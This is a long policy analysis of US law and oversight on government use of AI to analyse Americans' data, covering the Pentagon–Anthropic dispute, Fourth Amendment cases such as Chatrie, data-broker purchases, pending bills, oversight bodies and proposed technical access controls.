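In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contract's limits on surveillance, and each side made a claim about existing law. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to PBS's *Anthropic cannot in good conscience accede to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*. Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that the department would never do it because it is illegal. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if any such surveillance is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because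 the two sides mean different things by surveillance.

### Two meanings of "mass domestic surveillance"

The government leaves two large sources of Americans' data out of its definition of domestic surveillance, as Faiza Patel explains in Just Security. It excludes data it buys from brokers because it has not forced anyone to hand the data over, and it excludes foreign intelligence programmes that pick up Americans' messages because those programmes do not target Americans. Its definition therefore mainly covers deliberate, large-scale spying on Americans through wiretaps or compelled records, much of which the Fourth Amendment, FISA and the USA FREEDOM Act forbid. Patel argues that an agency is conducting surveillance if it gathers and analyses vast amounts of information about Americans, however it got the information.

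Suppose an official wants a list of everyone at the Columbus protest that Ruth Keller mentioned in her email. The official would need a warrant to demand phone locations from a technology company. Having a model search intercepted foreign messages for people who mention the protest would break the query rules for Section 702. But buying the phone locations from a broker may be legal, and the government's definition of surveillance does not include it.

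Anthropic's own definition seems to have fallen between the two. The company wanted to stop the military from using its model to spy on Americans, particularly by analysing location records, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). But it accepted the use of its tools on Section 702 data that includes Americans' messages, according to a *New Yorker* story cited in *Government AI is coming for your data*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group.

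For judging AI, a useful definition of domestic surveillance is the collection or analysis of information about large numbers of people in the United States, from any source, without grounds for suspecting each of them. The definition includes analysis because frontier models add most there. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists made this point to The Hill, saying that the limit used to be on collection and is now on analysis (Nazzaro, 2026, *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*). A drawback of the definition is that it would also cover some foreign intelligence work that Congress has approved.

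Michael also said that the Pentagon is "not the FBI" or the Department of Homeland Security. That fairly describes most of the armed forces, but the Pentagon includes the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told The Hill that the Pentagon seemed unlikely to want Anthropic's model for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. The strength of that reassurance depends on what those restrictions cover.

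### The third-party doctrine and Carpenter

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan traced the doctrine to two earlier cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips that the bank held, because the customer had taken the risk that the bank would pass the information on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

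The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of the cell sites that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court ruled that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, which generally requires a warrant. It treated them differently from bank records because they reveal far more about a person's life and because people do not really choose to share them, since a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one. The Court left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not decide whether police could obtain less than a week of location records without a warrant.

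### What the Court decided in Chatrie

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google's Location History logged a user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

The search had three steps. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been in the area during the hour around the robbery. Police picked nine of them and received two hours of data on their movements, including movements outside the area. They then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

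On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Kagan wrote for five of them. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police could choose their two hours from a complete record of a person's movements. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on. Kagan pointed out that Google had repeatedly prompted users to do so without telling them how often it would record their location. In her view, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

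The ruling left several questions open:

- **The warrant.** A lower court must decide whether it met the Fourth Amendment's requirements at each step. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that the second and third steps did not, because police chose whom to examine without going back to a magistrate.
- **The evidence.** Courts can admit evidence from a faulty warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, so Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling.
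- **Other records.** Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether police now need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the old doctrine still covered them but expected the majority's reasoning to spread.
- **Intelligence work.** Kagan wrote that a search for evidence of a crime generally needs a warrant. She did not consider what an intelligence agency would need for another purpose.

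The Court also did not decide whether running a model over records an agency already holds is a new search. The question matters because a model can draw conclusions from old data that nobody could have drawn when the agency acquired it.

In July 2025, Google began storing Location History, the data that made this case possible, on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Brokers can still sell location data from other apps.

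### Why agencies think they can buy the same data

The agencies argue that *Carpenter* limits what the government can force a company to disclose, and that buying data involves no force. In a January 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data for intelligence purposes. The memo appears in Criminal Legal News' *Federal government circumventing Fourth Amendment buying data data brokers*.

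The argument that agencies can legally buy records without a warrant has a reasonable basis. Rahbar (2022) explains in *Laundering Data* that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open-market transactions, and that a private company can buy the same records. *End-Running Warrants*, in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, adds that warrantless purchases do not break existing statutes. EPIC replies that the purchases get around the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned the bulk collection of domestic records under FISA. But that ban applies to the government's legal demands for records, not to purchases, so EPIC is describing a gap in the Act.

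In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who compares government purchases of location data to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The comparison is inexact because a landlord has no right to sell entry to a tenant's home, whereas a broker can usually sell location data to other customers. But those customers cannot arrest anyone, and the Fourth Amendment exists to restrain the government.

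The wording of *Chatrie* gives each side some support. In one passage, police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which fits the agencies' distinction. Elsewhere, they do so when they "access" or "acquire" the records, which would include buying them. The justices were not considering purchases, so the choice of verb settles little. The reasoning matters more, and it supports the critics. If people do not truly share their location with Google by using a phone feature, it is hard to see why they would share it with a broker by checking the weather on their phone.

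Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, questions the assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to data purchases, and notes that some government bodies have already concluded that it does. But no court appears to have directly decided the question, according to Resch. A test case is hard to bring because people seldom learn that an agency has bought their data. Until a court rules or Congress acts, agencies follow their own interpretation.

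### How agencies get the data, and what they have bought

Location data reaches the government through a chain of companies. Brokers pay app developers to include code that reports a phone's position, sometimes even when the app is closed. Location data also comes from online advertising. When an app has space for an advert, an automated auction can send the phone's location and advertising identifier to many potential buyers, who can keep the data even if they lose the auction. Larger brokers combine records from many suppliers and sell access to agencies.

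Documents and press reports describe purchases by both military and civilian agencies:

- US Special Operations Command was the buyer of the Muslim prayer app's location data, as Motherboard reported in 2020. The app had more than 98 million downloads worldwide.
- Defense Intelligence Agency analysts searched a commercial database for Americans' movements in five investigations over two and a half years, the agency disclosed in 2021.
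- Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database that adds over 100 billion records of internet traffic a day. Some include people's browsing history or the contents of their messages.
- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and ICE bought phone locations from the brokers Venntel and Babel Street. Records that the ACLU obtained from a lawsuit contain hundreds of thousands of location points from CBP's purchases.
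- The FBI signed a contract in 2022 for thousands of licences to search social media and other open sources with Babel Street's software.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent $420,000 on location data to study compliance with Covid restrictions and visits to schools.

Five investigations in two and a half years suggest that the Defense Intelligence Agency was using its database sparingly in 2021, so these examples do not show that every agency uses the data to watch Americans at scale. But the agency chose that restraint itself, and at the time analysts had to examine the results themselves, whereas an AI agent could examine every device in the same database.

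Agencies also share their existing records with each other. ICE has received taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from the Transportation Security Administration, according to Nazzaro. The Fourth Amendment rulings on location data concern how the government first obtains information, so they do little to limit this sharing. The main limit is the Privacy Act, which has a broad exception for "routine use".

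### Collection under Executive Order 12333

The government can collect communications overseas under Executive Order 12333 without buying them or getting a court order. Agencies can collect without naming a target when "technical or operational considerations" require it, as Patel explains in Just Security. For example, they can take all the calls into and out of a country, or everything that passes through a foreign data centre. The CIA has run bulk programmes that picked up Americans' financial records.

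Patel believes this collection is almost certainly far larger than Section 702's. Nobody outside government can check, because agencies do not have to publish figures for it as they do for Section 702. Most public knowledge of these programmes comes from Snowden's documents and senators who pressed for disclosures.

The agencies have rules for handling Americans' information in this data. They broadly resemble the Section 702 procedures on retention, masking and searches, but the executive branch writes and enforces the agencies' rules itself, and they differ between agencies.

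The difference is clearest at the FBI, which can search this data for information about Americans as long as the search is lawful and serves a "valid purpose". It doesn't need the written justification or the approval from a supervisor or lawyer that a Section 702 query requires.

### The executive branch's rules for data and AI

The government's 2024 *Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data that intelligence agencies buy, but each agency decides which datasets are sensitive and which protections to use. To judge sensitivity, an agency considers whether the data includes a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans, or more than a minimal volume that reveals their "pattern of life" over an extended period. Possible protections include restricting access, requiring written reasons and deleting Americans' information.

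Patel criticises the framework for not naming location data as sensitive. *Chatrie* has made that omission harder to defend because the Court found that two hours of location data deserved protection, while the framework's "pattern of life" test is aimed at longer records. The framework also does not address whether LLMs could weaken its protections, for example by identifying people whose names an agency had removed from the data.

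Later in 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with a framework that applied to intelligence holdings, including purchased data. It called for agencies to assess the risks and impact of their AI systems. Patel considered it an important step but thought it gave agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

President Trump rescinded both the memorandum and its framework on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced them. It bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes agency heads responsible for compliance. The agencies' use of AI must respect the Constitution and the laws that protect the privacy of "American citizens". That phrase leaves out permanent residents, whom the Constitution and surveillance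 law also protect.

A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little when the dispute is about what the law allows. If it is legal to buy location data from a city's phones, the ban does not stop an agency from using an AI model to analyse it. People who believe an agency has broken the memorandum's rules also cannot sue to enforce them, because the memorandum creates no legal rights.

Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy was to match the rules for other government systems as far as appropriate. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the rules may never become public. To guard against domestic surveillance, the policy would mainly need to limit what a model may do with data that an agency has acquired legally.

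EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the civil liberties language in NSPM-11 as "lip service". In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Klare sees a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025. The memorandum requires agencies to test AI systems and make sure they can control them, which supports Klare's view. But an agency could still use a reliable system, fully under its control, to profile protesters, so EPIC's criticism is more accurate on surveillance.

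### Who counts as a threat under NSPM-7

Many of these rules depend on an agency's purpose, so surveillance can widen under the same rules when the government changes what it considers a threat. In September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump issued another memorandum, NSPM-7. The administration presents it as a measure against domestic terrorism and organised political violence.

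Patel argues that it is broad enough to reach people and groups who simply oppose the administration. It calls for investigations of non-governmental organisations and their funders under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people working for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department. Patel says anti-American, anti-capitalist and anti-Christian views are among those that could attract attention.

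A domestic group's foreign connections can expose it to intelligence powers. The administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and some Palestinian non-profits as terrorist organisations, and an intelligence agency can then treat them as foreign targets. If an American charity has exchanged emails with a designated group, the agency may collect the charity's side of the correspondence and has a foreign intelligence reason to look at the relationship. It could then use an AI model to extend the search to the charity's donors and volunteers in bought data. Operation CHAOS also began with a search for foreign links to a domestic movement.

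Agencies still cannot target Americans under Section 702, and the FBI's guidelines forbid opening an assessment solely because of someone's speech. Political violence is a legitimate subject of investigation, and some of it may have foreign support. Patel's precedent for military abuse of foreign intelligence is the Army's CONUS Intel programme during the Vietnam War. She cites no case since NSPM-7 in which the Pentagon has used such powers against domestic groups. She writes that the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have so far taken most of the action against the administration's opponents.

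### The rules for each kind of data

The table covers the main ways an agency could obtain data for an AI system to analyse. National security agencies must also follow NSPM-11 wherever the data comes from, so the last column lists only other rules on AI.

| Data source | Legal basis | Does the agency need a warrant? | Other rule specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone locations that police demand from a company | The Fourth Amendment, under *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* | Generally yes, except in emergencies | None in either ruling |
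| Bank records and dialled numbers that police demand | The third-party doctrine, under *Miller* and *Smith* | Not under the Fourth Amendment | None in either ruling |
| Phone locations and other data from brokers | Purchase on the open market, with the 2024 framework for intelligence agencies | No, according to the agencies; courts have not decided | None in the 2024 framework |
| Messages to and from foreign targets | Section 702 | No, either to collect them or, under current procedures, to search for an American | None from Congress; any FISA court ruling is classified |
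| Communications collected in bulk overseas | Executive Order 12333 and each agency's procedures | No | None in the order |
| Records from other government agencies | The Privacy Act and its exceptions | No | White House budget office guidance, for systems outside national security |

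## Which institutional safeguards would bind an agency that uses AI?

Congress could close most of the gaps in current law, and its members have drafted bills that would close some of them. Each proposal responds to a past failure. Most would still let an agency comply with the text of the law while defeating its purpose, and AI gives agencies new ways to do so.

### A warrant before searching for Americans

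The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill, would require agencies to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for an American's messages, except in emergencies that threaten lives. Allie Maloney argues for it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes any renewal of Section 702 without such a rule, a position Guariglia (2026) summed up in *The 702 Ultimatum* as "Warrant Requirement or Bust".

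A warrant rule would probably have stopped the FBI's worst searches. When the FBI searched for 19,000 campaign donors, a judge would have asked what linked each donor to a foreign power, and its staff had no answer. In April 2024 the House rejected an amendment requiring warrants on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant to search Section 702 data for a US person. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the data is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment from collecting it. In 2025 the trial judge ruled that these searches need a warrant, just as police need one to look through a phone they have lawfully seized. The judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. The FISA court has not required a warrant.

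The agencies object that they would miss plots because warrants would be slow and few searches could meet the probable-cause standard. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told senators in 2023 that a warrant requirement would amount to a "de facto ban" on such searches.

A warrant requirement would make the FISA court busier. The FBI ran 7,413 queries about US persons in the year to November 2025, about twelve times the number of targets under probable-cause orders. But many of those queries returned nothing, so staff would file far fewer applications if they needed a warrant only to open the results, rather than to run each query.

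Maloney answers the probable-cause objection by arguing that the government could probably get a warrant if it had good reason to think an American was involved in a threat. That works for suspects but not for people like Ruth Keller, whom the FBI might want to warn. The 2024 amendment allowed searches with consent, but asking Ruth would alert her if she were helping Tarik. The emergency exception has a similar weakness, because agents often search to find out whether there is an emergency.

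The agencies have not shown how much intelligence they would lose if they needed a warrant to search for Americans. The privacy board reported in 2023 that they had not shown that these searches have "nearly as significant value" as Section 702 overall. The agencies could estimate the loss by reviewing the 9,089 queries that the Justice Department audited in the 2024 law's first year and recording whether each one produced useful intelligence and whether the facts at the time would have supported a warrant.

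AI makes a warrant rule easier to evade. An agent could tell a model to read Tarik's whole account and write a paragraph on each person who wrote to him. The agent would then get a paragraph about Ruth without searching for her. A warrant rule, like the present query rules, would have to cover what the system returns as well as what someone types. Even then, it would not cover data that agencies buy or communications they collect under Executive Order 12333 unless Congress extended it to them.

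### A ban on buying what would need a warrant

The agencies claim that *Carpenter* does not apply to data they buy. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would address this by banning the government from buying digital data about people that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect, according to testimony to a House subcommittee (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*). The House passed the bill in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act contains a similar ban, but neither bill is law.

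The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill because foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. That is a good reason to restrict the brokers too, but a weak reason to exempt agencies that can arrest people or put them on watch lists.

A ban defined by what needs a warrant would be unclear wherever Fourth Amendment law is unclear. After *Chatrie*, it would cover phone locations, but the Court has not decided whether shopping or browsing records need a warrant. Agency lawyers would decide that first, probably in secret. Guariglia gives the example of a model that infers someone's link to a mosque from visits to its website, reactions to its social media posts and their phone's location during services. Without the phone data, the model could still use the website visits and the reactions.

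An agency could also buy conclusions drawn from the data instead of the data itself. A contractor could keep the location records on its own computers, run a model on them and sell the agency a list of people who attend a certain mosque. The ban would need to cover anything a seller derives from the restricted data. It would also need a rule for records agencies already hold, since stopping new purchases would not make agencies delete old records.

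### Bans on AI for mass surveillance

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted several Democratic bills in 2026, and the wording of their surveillance clauses varies a great deal.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the strictest of the published texts in March. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover bought records and intercepted messages. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) grounds the ban in existing law, including the First and Fourth Amendments and FISA. The Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons but not those on surveillance.

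Under that wording, the Pentagon could not use AI to list everyone whose phone was at the Columbus protest, because it would have no legal basis specific to each person. But a "legal basis" is a weaker requirement than a warrant, and Pentagon lawyers would decide what qualifies. The bill also forbids using AI "solely" to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, but an official could comply by adding a second purpose, such as protecting a military base.

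Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed followed in June with the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). In a memo, the sponsors promised a ban on using military AI "for mass surveillance of persons inside the United States", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). The clause starts out stronger than Slotkin's because it calls for a warrant based on probable cause, but it ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

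That exception removes most of the bill's protection. If the Pentagon may lawfully buy location data from a city's phones, it can argue that analysing the data with AI is also lawful. The bill would therefore have much the same weakness as NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum, which bans only unlawful surveillance.

The Coons–Reed bill would also require the Pentagon's privacy director to assess AI systems that use data protected by the Privacy Act. But its list of exemptions from that requirement includes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The list is meant to describe weapons, so the drafting is muddled, and a Pentagon lawyer could use it to argue that an AI agent searching personal records needs no assessment.

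Three other proposals take different approaches:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict domestic surveillance and require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions", according to MeriTalk. The text before the U.S. Senate (2026) names "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" among the uses that the Secretary of Defense could designate as high-consequence. Approval would do little if the senior official wanted the surveillance, as FBI headquarters did in the 1960s.
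- Representative Foushee's amendment to the House defence bill, which the House Rules Committee published, would deny the Pentagon money for AI used in domestic surveillance that needs a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. Cutting off money is a strong penalty, but an agency that thinks its purchases need no warrant could carry on.
- Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act is mainly about weapons but also covers surveillance systems that use AI, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*.

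The Coons–Reed approach has advanced furthest in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee, with the Republican majority's agreement, put a version of it into its draft of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) found this version less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) described it as a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. That description matches the start of the Coons–Reed clause but leaves out the exception.

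The committee's bill would also create a central record of AI incidents, such as failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help identify faulty systems, but a model that profiled protesters as its users intended might never appear in the record.

Defense One (2026) reported that Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when the bill was announced and planned to offer parts of it as amendments. Slotkin won provisions in the committee's draft that her office called the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use," but she voted against the draft because of the Pentagon's budget and the war in Iran.

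The House version directs the Pentagon to update its own AI policy and leaves it more discretion. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but a motion to bring the committee's bill to the Senate floor failed 50 to 46, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). By September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

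All these bills are about the Pentagon, so they would cover the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency but not the FBI, the CIA or the Department of Homeland Security. Another 2026 bill that MeriTalk describes would extend its limits to any intelligence or logistical help the Pentagon gives other agencies. That would stop the Pentagon from running a forbidden search on ICE's behalf, but ICE could still run the search with its own tools.

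The law Congress has already passed is much weaker. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its "lawfulness" and "fairness". These rules set no limit on whose data a model may read. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomed the principle of Congress regulating this area but called the framework "threadbare".

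### Expiry dates and public counts

An expiry date ends a surveillance power unless Congress votes to keep it. It guards against programmes like the NSA's phone records collection, which a court renewed for years in secret orders. Expiry dates have given Congress its best chances to add limits. Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 in 2015, as that section was expiring, and set the present rules on FBI queries when it renewed Section 702 in 2024.

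The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 showed how agencies can get around this safeguard. The FISA court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies kept the programme after the law expired. Maloney sees a benefit in this, because Congress can debate reform without an immediate deadline. But agencies will have learned that they can weaken a deadline by renewing court approval shortly before it. Congress could prevent this by making the approvals expire with the law.

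Expiry dates can also remove safeguards. Under the 2024 law, the duty to audit every query about an American expires on the same date as the power to collect. A better law would let the power expire but keep the audits for as long as agencies hold the data. Executive Order 12333 and the practice of buying data have no expiry date. The Coons–Reed bill would make the Pentagon review each AI system again after three years, but the Pentagon itself would decide whether to keep using it.

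Mandatory public counts help outsiders tell how often agencies search for Americans, which they previously could not do. The yearly totals now cover Section 702, but not purchased data or collection under Executive Order 12333. An agency can also report a low number by leaving a type of search out of its definition, as the FBI's participants filter showed.

Query counts could become almost meaningless when agencies use AI, because one instruction might lead an AI agent to run thousands of searches, or to read an entire database without running anything that would be counted as a search. Counting the Americans about whom a system returned information, and how many of those results an official opened, would be more useful. Agencies would have to work out who is American, which could mean looking more closely at people's messages. They could reduce that intrusion by checking only a random sample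 and publishing an estimate with its margin of error.

### Lawyers who argue the other side

Since 2015 the FISA court has had to appoint an outside lawyer when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The 2024 law made a similar appointment the default when the court reviews the yearly Section 702 certifications. The rule addresses cases like the 2006 phone records order, in which a judge accepted the government's reading of "relevant" without hearing anyone challenge it.

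The government can weaken this safeguard by presenting a new tool as a routine change. If an agency described an AI search system as an improved version of its existing search box, the judge might see no new legal question to examine. Outside lawyers also depend on what the government tells them, and they cannot appeal on their own if they lose. Secrecy about a company's product may add to the problem. Guariglia warns that protecting vendors' commercial information too heavily can hide risks from Congress.

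In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment that would have brought outside lawyers into more FISA court cases, including sensitive ones involving political candidates, religious groups and the press, but it never became law. The usual objection is delay, which matters for an urgent wiretap but much less for a system an agency plans to run for years. Congress could require an outside lawyer and a technical expert whenever an agency first uses a model on data that contains Americans' messages. This requirement would not cover data that agencies buy or collect under Executive Order 12333, because the FISA court does not review those activities.

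### Inspectors general and the privacy board

An inspector general investigates an agency from the inside and reports to both its head and Congress. Many of the facts about Stellar Wind, the Carter Page wiretaps and the FBI's queries come from inspectors general. But their findings can take years to reach the public. The public report on Stellar Wind came out in 2009, nearly eight years after the programme began. The Secretary of Defense can also block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general if it involves sensitive intelligence matters, though Congress must be told.

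The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. It can read classified files and publish its conclusions, but it cannot stop a programme. Its 2014 report helped discredit the phone records programme. The law limits the board to overseeing counterterrorism, so an agency could avoid its scrutiny by justifying an AI system as a tool against drug trafficking or foreign espionage.

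The Senate committee's defence bill relies on the Pentagon's own operational testing office to check that AI systems work as intended. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Protected whistleblowing

Christopher Pyle and Edward Snowden both took their concerns to the press. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff can instead report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. If the complaint appears credible, the inspector general passes it to the agency's head, who must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Other laws forbid reprisals.

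In 2019, an intelligence officer used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson told Congress that the complaint existed, but lawmakers received it only after a public dispute.

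An official could use the same argument to block a complaint about AI, saying that a model's analysis of bought data is lawful and therefore no cause for urgent concern. AI also reduces the number of people who could complain. CONUS Intel needed agents in many cities, any of whom might have objected. A few analysts could run a much larger search with AI.

The bill that MeriTalk describes would protect staff who report AI misuse or civil liberties violations, and set up confidential and anonymous channels for their reports. The U.S. Senate's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a section on changing whistleblower protections. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the defence bill would also have the government's chief auditor study those protections and the Pentagon's use of nondisclosure agreements. Protections for Pentagon staff would do more good if they also covered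 the contractors who build and run the Pentagon's AI systems.

### When the president can dismiss the overseers

In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

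Trump had also dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with one member, too few to act as a board. The law gives members six-year terms but does not expressly limit the president's power to remove them. Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone records searches in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that the law implied such a limit and ordered two of the members reinstated. An appeals court suspended the order. The day after Walton's ruling, the Supreme Court indicated in a case about two labour and employment boards that a president may generally dismiss executive officials without giving a reason.

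Some overseers kept working. The Justice Department's inspector general published the review of FBI queries in 2025, and the privacy board's staff published their report on Section 702 in 2026. But staff cannot vote on recommendations on the board's behalf, and Maloney writes that the board can no longer issue critical reports.

An overseer whom the president can dismiss can still help catch mistakes and check officials who act without the president's support. For example, finding the flaw in the FBI's default search setting didn't require defying a president. Such an overseer offers much less protection if the president wants the surveillance. When Trump dismissed Atkinson in 2020, months after the Ukraine complaint, he gave Congress the required notice but put Atkinson on leave immediately. Congress restricted that use of leave in 2022, but an inspector general who knows dismissal is possible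 may still avoid a confrontation.

In 2004, an election year, the acting Attorney General and the FBI director forced a change by threatening to resign, even though President Bush could have dismissed them. The threat worked because Bush wanted to avoid losing them publicly. It would have had little effect on a president who was willing to dismiss them.

Federal judges have much stronger protection, since a president cannot dismiss them. This is the best argument for warrants and for giving the FISA court a role in approving AI systems. But the court learns about most violations from Justice Department lawyers, who answer to the Attorney General. If those lawyers stop looking for violations, the court will hear about few of them. A law that lets people sue over surveillance would be another way to bring cases before a judge, though people would need some way to find out that an agency had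 watched them.

Congress could also suspend an agency's authority to run AI models on Americans' data whenever the privacy board lacks a quorum or the agency has gone too long without a confirmed inspector general. This would give presidents a reason not to dismiss overseers. But a few senators could then shut down a useful programme by refusing to confirm anyone, so the law would need to allow for a short vacancy.

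## Which technical controls could make AI searches of personal data checkable?

Laws and overseers can restrain an agency's AI searches only if somebody can find out what the system searched for and what it read. Engineers can build a record of this, along with some limits, into the database that holds the personal data. These controls work the same way whichever model the agency connects, whereas a refusal that a company trains into its model may disappear when the agency switches to another one.

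### Where a control could act on a request

Suppose an official types "Who is organising this protest?" into an AI agent with access to an agency's intercepted messages. Ruth Keller's email, with its line about the protest in Columbus, is among them. The request goes through four stages:

1. The agent turns the question into searches, perhaps dozens of them, some by keyword and some by meaning. The database could refuse to run them unless the official's stated purpose covers this data.
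2. The database returns the closest matches, including Ruth's email. It could hold back Americans' messages, replace names with numbers or stop after a set number of people.
3. The model reads the messages and infers who is in charge. The agency could keep it from combining them with other sources, such as bought phone locations.
4. The model writes a report that names three people. The system could mask the names, and a second official could check the report before anyone else receives it.

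Inference is the hardest of these to control. Faiza Patel notes in Just Security that AI companies concede they have no reliable way to look inside a working model and check its reasoning. So the agency can control only what data the model receives and what happens to its output.

The present rules for Section 702 data might not catch the request. They define a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve stored data, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and extra protections apply when those terms are reasonably likely to identify specific US persons. The terms "protest" and "statehouse" don't identify anyone, so the search would not need advance approval and the Justice Department would have no duty to audit it, though it would still break the general rule that a query must be likely to find foreign intelligence.

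### Purposes, partitions and caps

With purpose-based access, the official chooses an authorised purpose and a case number, and the database gives the AI agent a temporary credential that opens only the records approved for that purpose. The agent could not reach other records, however it phrased its searches. Intelligence agencies already restrict access to whole collections by purpose. The National Counterterrorism Center can search raw Section 702 messages only if they were collected under the counterterrorism certification, and generally only the NSA and the CIA receive raw messages collected under the drug trafficking certification.

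A finer version, in which officials declare a purpose for each request, depends on their honesty. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents' access to websites, recognises the same problem. A digital signature proves who declared a purpose and that nobody altered it, but not that the purpose is true. An official could enter "foreign influence on protests", which was the CIA's reason for Operation CHAOS. The signature would at least tie a named person to a claim that an auditor could compare with the searches.

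An agency could also store Americans' messages separately, so that the agent's ordinary credential would not open them. Like the FBI's changed search default, this would prevent searches that nobody meant to run. But it would be hard to know which messages to separate. Kulshrestha and Mayer (2022), in *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, point out that the agencies deliberately do not collect the location or nationality of people who write to their targets, so Ruth's email could remain in the general store. The agency would also have to restrict access to any embeddings made from the separated messages, since an agent could use them to search those messages by meaning.

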